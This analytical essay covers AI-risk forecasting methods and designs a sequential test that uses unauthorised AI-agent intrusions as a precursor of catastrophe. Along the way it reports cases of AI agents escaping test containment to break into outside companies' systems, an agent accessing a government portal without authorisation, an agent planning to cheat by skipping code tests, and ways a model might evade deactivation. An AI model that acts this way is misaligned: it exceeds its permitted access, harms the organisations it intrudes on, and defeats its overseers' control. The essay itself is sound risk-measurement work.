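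The same calculation can predict that an answer will widen a disagreement. A concerned participant called Riley, at 30%, would fall to 15% if three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, and rise to nearly 34% if they didn't. A sceptic called Claire would stay at one in a billion either way. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates and Claire gave it 1%, for a combined chance of about 5%. The expected gap between Riley and Claire therefore grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

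If the replication question resolved yes, the result would favour the concerned group's forecast of it over the sceptics' by 25 to 1. It would have much less effect on the main disagreement, which is about the probability of catastrophe. The sceptics' median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, while the concerned group's median would stay at 25%. If the question resolved no, the concerned group's median would fall to about 23%.

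Concerned participants also disagreed about whether a yes answer should make them more or less worried. Some would worry more because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than expected, while others would worry less because evaluators had found the danger in time for people to respond. Anyone registering this precursor would therefore need to state whether a yes would raise or lower their estimate of the risk, and by how much.

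The estimates are rough. The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version, although the wording was almost the same. The sceptics' median value of the answer rose from 0.05% to 0.90% of the maximum. Longer thought may have improved the forecasts, but forecasters had only ten minutes for most of the other questions.

METR or a similar project would have to conclude that models have all three abilities, so the unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's test runs do not by themselves meet the definition. The third ability, evading deactivation, is especially ambiguous. A model might rent servers from several companies so that new copies replace any that are shut down, or it might break into a secure data centre and hide there. Both could count, though breaking into a secure data centre is much harder.

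The answer also depends on what evaluators decide to test and publish. If they avoid the most dangerous experiments, the answer could be no even if models have the abilities. A better registration would name several evaluators, set a minimum test for each ability, and resolve the three abilities separately. It would provide some evidence before 2030 and show where progress had stopped.

### Questions from conditional trees

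In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk to find more informative questions. The main question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Interviewees gave their own probability and then chose two to five earlier events that would change it substantially.

A conditional tree shows how each event would change the probability. Suppose an expert starts at 10%. If developers had to shut down an AI because it was seeking power, the estimate might rise to 20%. If governments then failed to respond, it might rise to 30%. McCaslin and colleagues asked for events that the expert thought at least 10% likely, given the earlier events on the same branch. This threshold ruled out alarming events that almost certainly wouldn't happen.

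McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event and how it would affect their view of AI risk. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the platform questions.

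Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as those from the other source (*p* = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The most informative tree question was about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response. It provided 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The best question resolving by 2030 provided 3.6%. It would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems in some country prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze assets belonging to enough people for more than a year.

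Eight forecasters are too few to support a precise ratio, and another eight might give a very different one. An average of 6.3% could mean that all eight found the question useful, but it could also come from one person at about 51% and seven at zero. All eight were also relatively sceptical about AI risk, so the ninefold advantage describes what a small group of sceptics thought would change their minds.

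The comparison also gave the trees an advantage, because the 13 tree questions were a filtered subset of the 75, while nobody had chosen the platform questions for their information about extinction. The comparison therefore shows that popularity is a poor way to choose such questions, but not that lengthy interviews are necessary. The researchers could test whether interviews are needed by asking other forecasters to write informative questions without them, filtering both sets in the same way, and having a new group judge them.

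Some of the most informative questions are about events that are close to catastrophes themselves. Large-scale deaths from AI would change many people's estimates, but waiting for them saves little time if they are almost as rare as the final harm. The 10% minimum reduces this problem for the person interviewed, but a sceptic who later forecasts the question may think the event much less likely.

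It is also unclear whether people will update their estimates as they predict. A sceptic who says that a disaster would raise their estimate tenfold might decide, after one happens, that the circumstances were unusual. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030. The eight forecasters' answers could serve as a preregistered record of their linking assumptions, provided that nobody changes the answers before then.

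### The 2022 tournament after three years

Both studies grew out of disagreement like that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others improve their forecasts. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

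Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A separate sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

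Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of AI systems (in mathematics, general knowledge and reading) and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
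| QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The product of the four likelihood ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1. That would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent, but rapid progress in language models probably contributed to all of them. If the four outcomes together provided only as much evidence as one, the ratio would be between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

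The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and these climate technologies, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

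Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about slow trends and about unlikely events that didn't happen. Success on such questions is weak evidence that a rule would estimate the risk of a disaster accurately.

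### What the missing correlation can show

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Institute concludes that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose estimates of long-term risk are most credible.

With only 38 questions, luck may hide much of the difference in skill. Suppose the average correlation between people's scores on any two questions is 0.01. The share of the variation in their average scores that reflects consistent skill is then

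$$\frac{38\times0.01}{1+37\times0.01}\approx0.28$$

The rest is noise, which weakens any measured correlation with risk estimates. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and a person's risk estimate would be measured as about 0.16 (0.3 × √0.28). With 169 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be significant, so the test would have only about an even chance of detecting it.

The 0.01 correlation between scores on different questions is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 0.05, the same test would detect a true correlation of 0.3 nearly 90% of the time. Even at 0.01, the test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 more than 90% of the time. Failure to detect a correlation is therefore reasonable evidence against a strong relationship, but not against a modest one.

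An overall correlation near zero could also result from two opposite relationships that cancel out. People who expect little change may have scored well on unlikely events that didn't happen and badly on AI progress. If they also gave low estimates of AI risk, those estimates would tend to go with better scores on the first kind of question and worse scores on the second. The Institute could test this by calculating the correlation separately for each kind of question, ideally with the categories registered before the 2030 results arrive.

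These data weaken two common arguments. The tournament does not support dismissing worried experts as poor forecasters, since experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' earlier records also do not make 0.38% the more credible estimate of extinction. But the lack of correlation does not show that the two estimates are equally good, and even a strong correlation would not by itself establish skill at estimating very small probabilities.

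More tournament questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would therefore favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The answer also depends on one person's judgement, so it would be better to combine this question with others about measured capabilities.

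### Asking for very small probabilities

People's estimates for rare events may depend on how researchers ask for them. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' lowest estimate of catastrophe rose a thousandfold, from 0.0000001% at the start to 0.0001% at the end. One sceptic raised an estimate only to correct a typo, which is easy to make with so many zeros. The group's median hardly changed, but an average of logarithms would be sensitive to such an error.

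In 2023, the Institute planned to look for better ways to elicit low probabilities. A commenter on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* distinguished measuring how well people handle small numbers from finding ways to reduce their errors. The commenter suggested recalculating the tournament's results without the forecasters who handled small probabilities badly, or giving their forecasts less weight.

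The same comment discusses comparisons with other events and answers in the form "1 in *x*". A forecaster might find it easier to choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 than between 0.1% and 0.0001%. Comparisons could also expose inconsistencies. If someone gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 1 in a billion, but thinks it more likely than an event with a known probability of 1 in a million, they have to change one of those answers.

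When the Institute published its summary of the 38 resolved questions, it had not yet released its work on methods for improving low-probability forecasts. To test such a method, researchers could randomly assign forecasters to different formats and score them on many rare events with known outcomes. Testing it only on questions about extinction could show whether the answers became more consistent, but not whether they became more accurate.

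## Counting precursors of AI harm, with a worked test

In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating computers themselves) from several developers entered other organisations' systems without permission. Such intrusions are a natural choice of precursor to register because they are far more common than catastrophes and easier to confirm than an agent's ability to evade shutdown.

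Precursors still have to be counted consistently. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that harms can be counted only once institutions define and record them. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that now let doctors count cases of liver damage from a drug. For AI, the main public records are two databases built mostly from news reports.

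### What the two databases record

Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which to include. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors, who must find a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, a harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. An event counts as a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked.

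Editors attach every report about the same event to one record. They do not judge whether the allegations are true, so the database is useful for finding possible precursors but not for establishing whether they occurred.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. A news service supplies clusters of articles about AI, and language models sort them into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry for the same event.

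The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows the difference. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI Incident Database has one record of the intrusion, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. The OECD monitor has at least five entries about it, so anyone counting entries would count the same intrusion at least five times. The first entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dates from July 21. Others followed on July 25, July 28 and August 6. The August 23 entry, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, combines the case with others involving Anthropic and Meta.

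### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents combines the rate of harm per use, the amount of use, and the likelihood that someone reports the harm. The paper illustrates this with chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it.

Mengesha and colleagues found two matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The number of harmful conversations in those records rose from two to at least 10,014, almost entirely because two records summarised many conversations at once. Using surveys, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI, they separately estimated that US users had 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm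 rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%.

These estimates are rough because they assume that OpenAI's figures apply to other companies' chatbots. If the estimates are right, registered forecasts of "more harm each year" and "less harm per conversation" would both have been correct. If a forecaster had registered only that chatbots would become more dangerous, without specifying a measure, the forecast could have been scored as correct or incorrect.

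Editors' choices also affect the trend. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular review of new records, lists 101 for August to October 2025. The next edition lists 108, and the count for February to April 2026 was 109 (inferred from record numbers). Atherton's edition for May to July 2026 lists 148, an increase of 36%, but at least 15 of those records came from a deliberate search of local news in Kosovo, and others describe events from as early as 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

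The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match. By mid-September 2026 it had counted about 17,629 incidents and hazards, but their share of all AI news had fallen. Neither trend measures the rate of harm, because nobody knows how the number of news articles relates to the number of times people use AI.

### The intrusions of 2026

The table shows the clearest cases, using the records for Hugging Face and those listed in the AI Incident Database's *AI evaluation organizations*.

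| Developer | Outside systems its agents entered | Records |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and other services, in July | 1 |
| Anthropic | Three companies, in tests disclosed on July 30 | 3 |
| Google | Three companies, in a test in May | 1 |

Anthropic's and Google's agents each entered three companies' systems, but editors made three records for Anthropic and one for Google. Separate records may be reasonable for Anthropic, since its cases involved three different models, but a test that counted records would give Anthropic three times as much weight as Google. Asking whether each developer had at least one intrusion in the year avoids the problem.

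The OECD's August entry says that Meta's models also escaped and attacked outside systems, but its summary doesn't separate what each company's models did, so a resolver could not count Meta on that basis.

All these cases occurred during tests of cyber abilities. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models were running with reduced safeguards and that the main one was for internal research only. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often publicly available agents break into systems. Intrusions can also begin during other work. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal during a research task.

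The cases are also not independent. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but they were communicating with one another, so the attack provides far fewer than 700 independent observations. The three Anthropic tests all involved the same contractor, Irregular. A fault in a contractor's test environment can cause several intrusions, and it can affect every developer the contractor works for. The UK AI Security Institute's tests may be another common cause, since they produced unsanctioned actions by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

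### A measure that ran out of range

Forecasters could register a measure of ability instead of counting intrusions. METR's time horizon, for example, is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its estimate for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was already at least 16 hours.

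If A's supporters had registered a horizon of 40 hours for that model and B's had registered 20, METR's tasks could not have shown who was right. A registration can reduce this risk by naming a harder set of tasks in advance and requiring testers to run both sets on the same models while the old set can still measure them. This requires funding the harder tasks years before they are needed.

A yearly count of developers that had an intrusion also has a ceiling. Once every developer has one each year, the count can't rise, even if the intrusions become more severe.

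### The event and the resolver

In the following test, the harm is an AI system killing at least 1,000 people through actions that nobody authorised. Under model A, the chance of this is 1% each year, and under model B it is 0.1%. All numbers in the test are illustrative.

The precursor is an unauthorised intrusion by a developer's AI agent into another organisation's computer system. An intrusion counts only if an investigator independent of the developer confirms it and it either causes at least $1 million in documented losses or interrupts a service for at least a day. Intrusions count whether they happen during tests or ordinary use.

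The registration names five developers. For each calendar year, the resolver records whether each developer had at least one such intrusion. A's forecast is a 20% chance per developer-year, and B's is 5%.

Each intrusion counts toward the year in which it happened, even if it was reported in a later year. The AI Incident Database dates Anthropic's three cases July 30, but Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the tests as far back as April. The resolver should therefore wait a year before scoring, which delays every result but avoids most arguments over late discoveries.

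The resolver could be a panel of three security investigators. Each side would choose one, and those two would choose the third. The panel needs its own funding and a right to see evidence. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR and the research firm Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had requested it and limited it to events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Even if accurate, the analysis could miss an intrusion in June.

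*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes some of the evidence such a panel would need, including records of the tools an agent used and its written reasoning. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Developers would have to agree to keep these records for every agent, which costs money and may expose trade secrets or users' private data.

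### Five developers, or about two

The sequential test of 20% against 5% takes 19 to 28 years on average with one developer. Five independent developers would reduce this to about four to six years.

Developers hire the same contractors, use similar methods and face the same new weaknesses in software. Suppose the correlation between any two developers in the same year is 0.3. If one has an intrusion, the chance that a particular other developer has one too rises from 20% to 44% under A, and from 5% to 34% under B. For *m* developers with correlation ρ, the design effect is

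$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+4\times0.3=2.2$$

Five developers then provide about as much evidence as 2.3 independent ones, and the test takes about eight to 12 years.

With a correlation of 0.3, even 100 developers would provide no more evidence than 3.3 independent ones, so the test would still take about six to nine years. Adding developers who use different contractors and methods would help more, because it would reduce the correlation.

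Both sides can build the correlation into their forecasts instead of correcting for it afterwards. One way is to use the beta-binomial model, which assumes that all five developers share a level of danger that varies from year to year. The table shows how strongly a year's result favours one side, with no correlation and with a correlation of 0.3.

| Developers with an intrusion that year | If independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
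|---|---|---|
| 0 | B by 2.4 to 1 | B by 1.7 to 1 |
| 1 | A by 2.0 to 1 | A by 2.6 to 1 |
| 2 | A by 9.6 to 1 | A by 3.6 to 1 |
| 3 | A by 45 to 1 | A by 4.6 to 1 |
| 5 | A by 1,024 to 1 | A by 7.4 to 1 |

If all five developers have an intrusion in the same year, a test that assumed independence would end immediately with overwhelming evidence for A. Under the correlated forecast, this counts mostly as one bad year, which is surely more sensible if a single flaw in widely used software was responsible. By Wald's formula, the correlated test takes about eight years on average if A is right and ten if B is right.

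The test's weak point is its assumed correlation of 0.3, which nobody can estimate well from a few years of data on five companies. If the correlation were 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the test would take about 11 to 17 years. The two sides could require the result to hold at both values, but the test would then take the longer time.

### The stopping rule

The likelihood ratio is checked once a year, after the resolver's verdict, and the test stops when the ratio reaches 20 to 1 in either direction. The higher thresholds and annual checks add a year or two to the average lengths from Wald's formula. With the correlated forecasts, B wins after six years without an intrusion. If B is right, there is a 39% chance that the first six years pass without one. A needs at least two bad years to win.

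The test also ends after 15 years if neither side has won. By a rough calculation, the chance of this is about one in five if B is right and slightly lower if A is right.

The intrusions of 2026 can't count towards the result, because they are the reason for choosing this precursor. But the two sides should use them as a trial run. If three of the five developers qualified in 2026, a year that bad had about a 15% chance under the correlated version of A and about 3% under B. If such years are now normal, both registered rates are too low, and the two sides should raise them before the test begins.

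### What each side agrees to conclude

A win for either side on precursors is evidence about deaths only if a registered assumption links the two. The earlier example assumed that a high precursor rate has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B. Under that assumption, a 20 to 1 win for A favours A's account of the harm by 2.4 to 1, and a 20 to 1 win for B favours B's account by 3.0 to 1.

The registration should turn these ratios into the numbers that people will have to announce.

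| Starting view | Annual chance of the harm now | If A wins | If B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confident in A | 0.96% | 0.98% | 0.88% |
| Even odds | 0.55% | 0.74% | 0.33% |
| 95% confident in B | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

Even a decade of results would hardly change the views of confident people on either side, and it is better for them to learn this before paying for the test. If they think the results should change their views more, they can register a stronger link between intrusions and deaths, and accept losing more confidence if the results go against them.

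### Under-reporting

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion, and that OpenAI's agents also reached other outside systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but a victim with a weaker security team might never have noticed it.

If investigators miss enough intrusions, the test can favour the wrong forecast. In the independent version of the test, the evidence tends to favour A over time if the recorded rate is above about 11% per developer-year, and B if it is below. If the true rate is 20%, as A forecast, but investigators confirm only half of the intrusions, the recorded rate is 10% and the evidence will slowly favour B.

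Better reporting can also distort the result. For example, developers might search their old logs after a rival's scandal and find intrusions they would otherwise have missed.

One remedy is to register the share of intrusions that investigators will probably confirm. If both sides agree that this share is half, their forecasts fall to 10% and 2.5%, and the test takes roughly twice as long, between 18 and 27 years with a design effect of 2.2.

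The other remedy is to find more of the intrusions. Epidemiologists estimate missing cases by comparing two lists. If developers' logs show ten intrusions, outside organisations report eight, and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. The estimate is too low if the same conspicuous cases tend to appear on both lists, and it is very imprecise with so few events. Investigators could use this method on all unauthorised access, including harmless cases, and apply the estimated proportion missed to the damaging cases. They would then have to assume that people miss harmless and damaging intrusions equally often, although damage probably makes an intrusion easier to notice.

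The law does not yet give a resolver the data it would need. Mengesha and colleagues explain that California's law on frontier AI and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a handful of developers and do not require public disclosure. The EU requires reports of serious incidents, but they go to different authorities with no duty to combine or publish them. A resolver would therefore need a separate agreement with each developer. Those that refused might be the ones with the most to hide, so leaving them out could bias the test towards B.

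### Models that change during the test

A decade-long test would cover many generations of AI models. A's 20% might be right for the agents of 2027 but far too low for those of 2032, when developers may run a thousand times as many.

Stating the rate per million hours of agent use would distinguish greater danger from greater use, but only if developers agreed to report those hours by type of task.

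Starting a new test for each generation of models would keep the comparison clean but leave too little data. Even three years without any intrusion would favour B by only about 4.5 to 1 with the correlated forecasts.

A better remedy is for each side to register a new forecast every January. The yearly likelihood ratios can still be multiplied, and the error guarantee still holds, provided that each forecast comes before the year it covers. But the test then compares two groups of forecasters rather than two fixed models. After a bad year, B's supporters could raise their forecast from 5% to 18% and lose very little from then on. The registration should therefore require scoring both the original and the revised forecasts each year and publishing both scores.

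### Contested definitions

As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Their working definition covers near misses as well as harm. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that three of the database incidents it cites may not qualify under some definitions, and that reviewers classify incidents differently depending on their experience.

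Even experienced editors change their rules for recording incidents. Two years after the AI Incident Database launched, its editors had a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet caused a specific event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how they created separate categories for these reports. The October 2026 guide also allows a record for a whole campaign alongside records for single events within it. Both changes seem sensible, but either could alter a count even if the underlying events stayed the same.

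The count for 2026 depends on how strictly a resolver applies the clause on independent confirmation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion itself, so that case is easy to confirm. The database doesn't identify the companies in the Anthropic and Google cases, so a strict resolver might count only one developer for the year, while a more lenient one would count three. In the independent version of the test, the evidence for A is 2 to 1 with one developer and 45 to 1 with three. The damage clause could exclude even Hugging Face, since the OECD's first entry reports that no customer data was stolen, and a resolver would need figures for losses or downtime.

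The two sides can find such problems by having the panel judge about 20 past and invented cases before the test begins. They then rewrite any clause the panel members disagree on. This takes time and tends to produce narrow definitions that leave out real warnings. If the final wording excludes half of all intrusions, the test takes about twice as long.

### How registered rivals dispute a result

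Careful registration doesn't guarantee that the losing side will accept the result. The Cogitate Consortium, an international group of researchers, tested two theories of consciousness with the help of the theories' leading supporters. The consortium and the two camps registered the design, the conflicting predictions and the interpretation of each possible outcome in advance. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

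According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts form a unified whole. The theory's supporters predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network including the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of this theory predicted a burst of activity when the image appeared and another when it disappeared.

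The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. They did not find the lasting synchronisation that the first theory required, and generally did not find the second burst that the other required. Some other predictions of each theory succeeded. idw's press release *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025) says the results challenge core assumptions of both theories.

Supporters of both theories continued to defend them. A supporter of the workspace theory could argue, for example, that people may barely notice an image disappearing, in which case no second burst should follow. The dispute had already become bitter in 2023, after the consortium announced its first results. That year, as PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* recounts, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They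 mainly questioned whether the theory could be tested at all, which no result of the experiment could have settled.

The registration listed which results would count against each theory, but not how strongly. If supporters of the workspace theory had given the second burst a 95% chance and their opponents had given it 50%, its absence would have favoured the opponents by 10 to 1. If the supporters had given it 60% instead, the ratio would have been 1.25 to 1. Ferrante and colleagues call for a more quantitative way of testing theories.

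The intrusion test has such numbers, which should reduce disputes about what its result means. A's supporters could still reject an unfavourable result by saying that the definition left out the dangerous kind of intrusion. To guard against this, each side could list, before the test, every objection it would accept as grounds for cancelling the result. A long list would make the test less useful, but readers would at least know that in advance.

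Both theories made some predictions that failed, and A and B could both be wrong too. The test of intrusions therefore needs the same separate check as the earthquake forecasts, so that it can reject the winner if it doesn't fit the record.

### Precautions that change the outcome

After the Hugging Face intrusion, both companies strengthened their safeguards. Such responses are the best reason to watch for precursors, but they make a test of precursors harder to interpret.

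The precautions could first change the number of intrusions. Suppose A's 20% is right until the first serious case, which prompts all five developers to halve their risk. The new rate of 10% is below the 11% at which the evidence starts to favour B. A could then lose partly because people took the early intrusions seriously. A's supporters can avoid this by registering two rates, such as 20% before the first confirmed intrusion and 10% after it. B's supporters should do the same, and if both sides halve their forecasts, the rest of the test will take about twice as long.

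Precautions could also stop intrusions from predicting deaths. If developers fix what went wrong after every intrusion, intrusions may remain common while the danger of a catastrophe falls. After a decade without a catastrophe, A's supporters could then say that their warning had prevented one, B's supporters could say that one had never been likely, and the record would fit both claims.

To separate them, each side can register the chance of the harm with and without a specific list of precautions, such as cutting test systems off from the internet. The resolver records which precautions each developer adopts, and when. Nobody will ever observe the world without these precautions, so the half of the forecasts that assume their absence can never be scored.

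Developers could recover some of that evidence by running older agents with the old safeguards inside a sealed simulation. This would show whether the precautions reduce unauthorised actions, but not how many deaths they prevent. Developers would also have to keep dangerous models available for years and rely on the simulation to contain them, and the intrusions of 2026 began with agents that were supposed to be contained. Comparing developers that adopt a precaution early with those that adopt it late is safer, but five developers are too few for a reliable comparison, and the early adopters may already have been more careful.

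Effective precautions also make the direct test longer. Suppose they lower A's annual chance of the harm from 1% to 0.2% and B's from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would then take about 2,000 years without the harm, rather than 331, to favour B by 20 to 1. No developer should delay a useful precaution to keep the test short, so the two sides have to accept that they will learn less about how dangerous the precursor was if people respond to it well.
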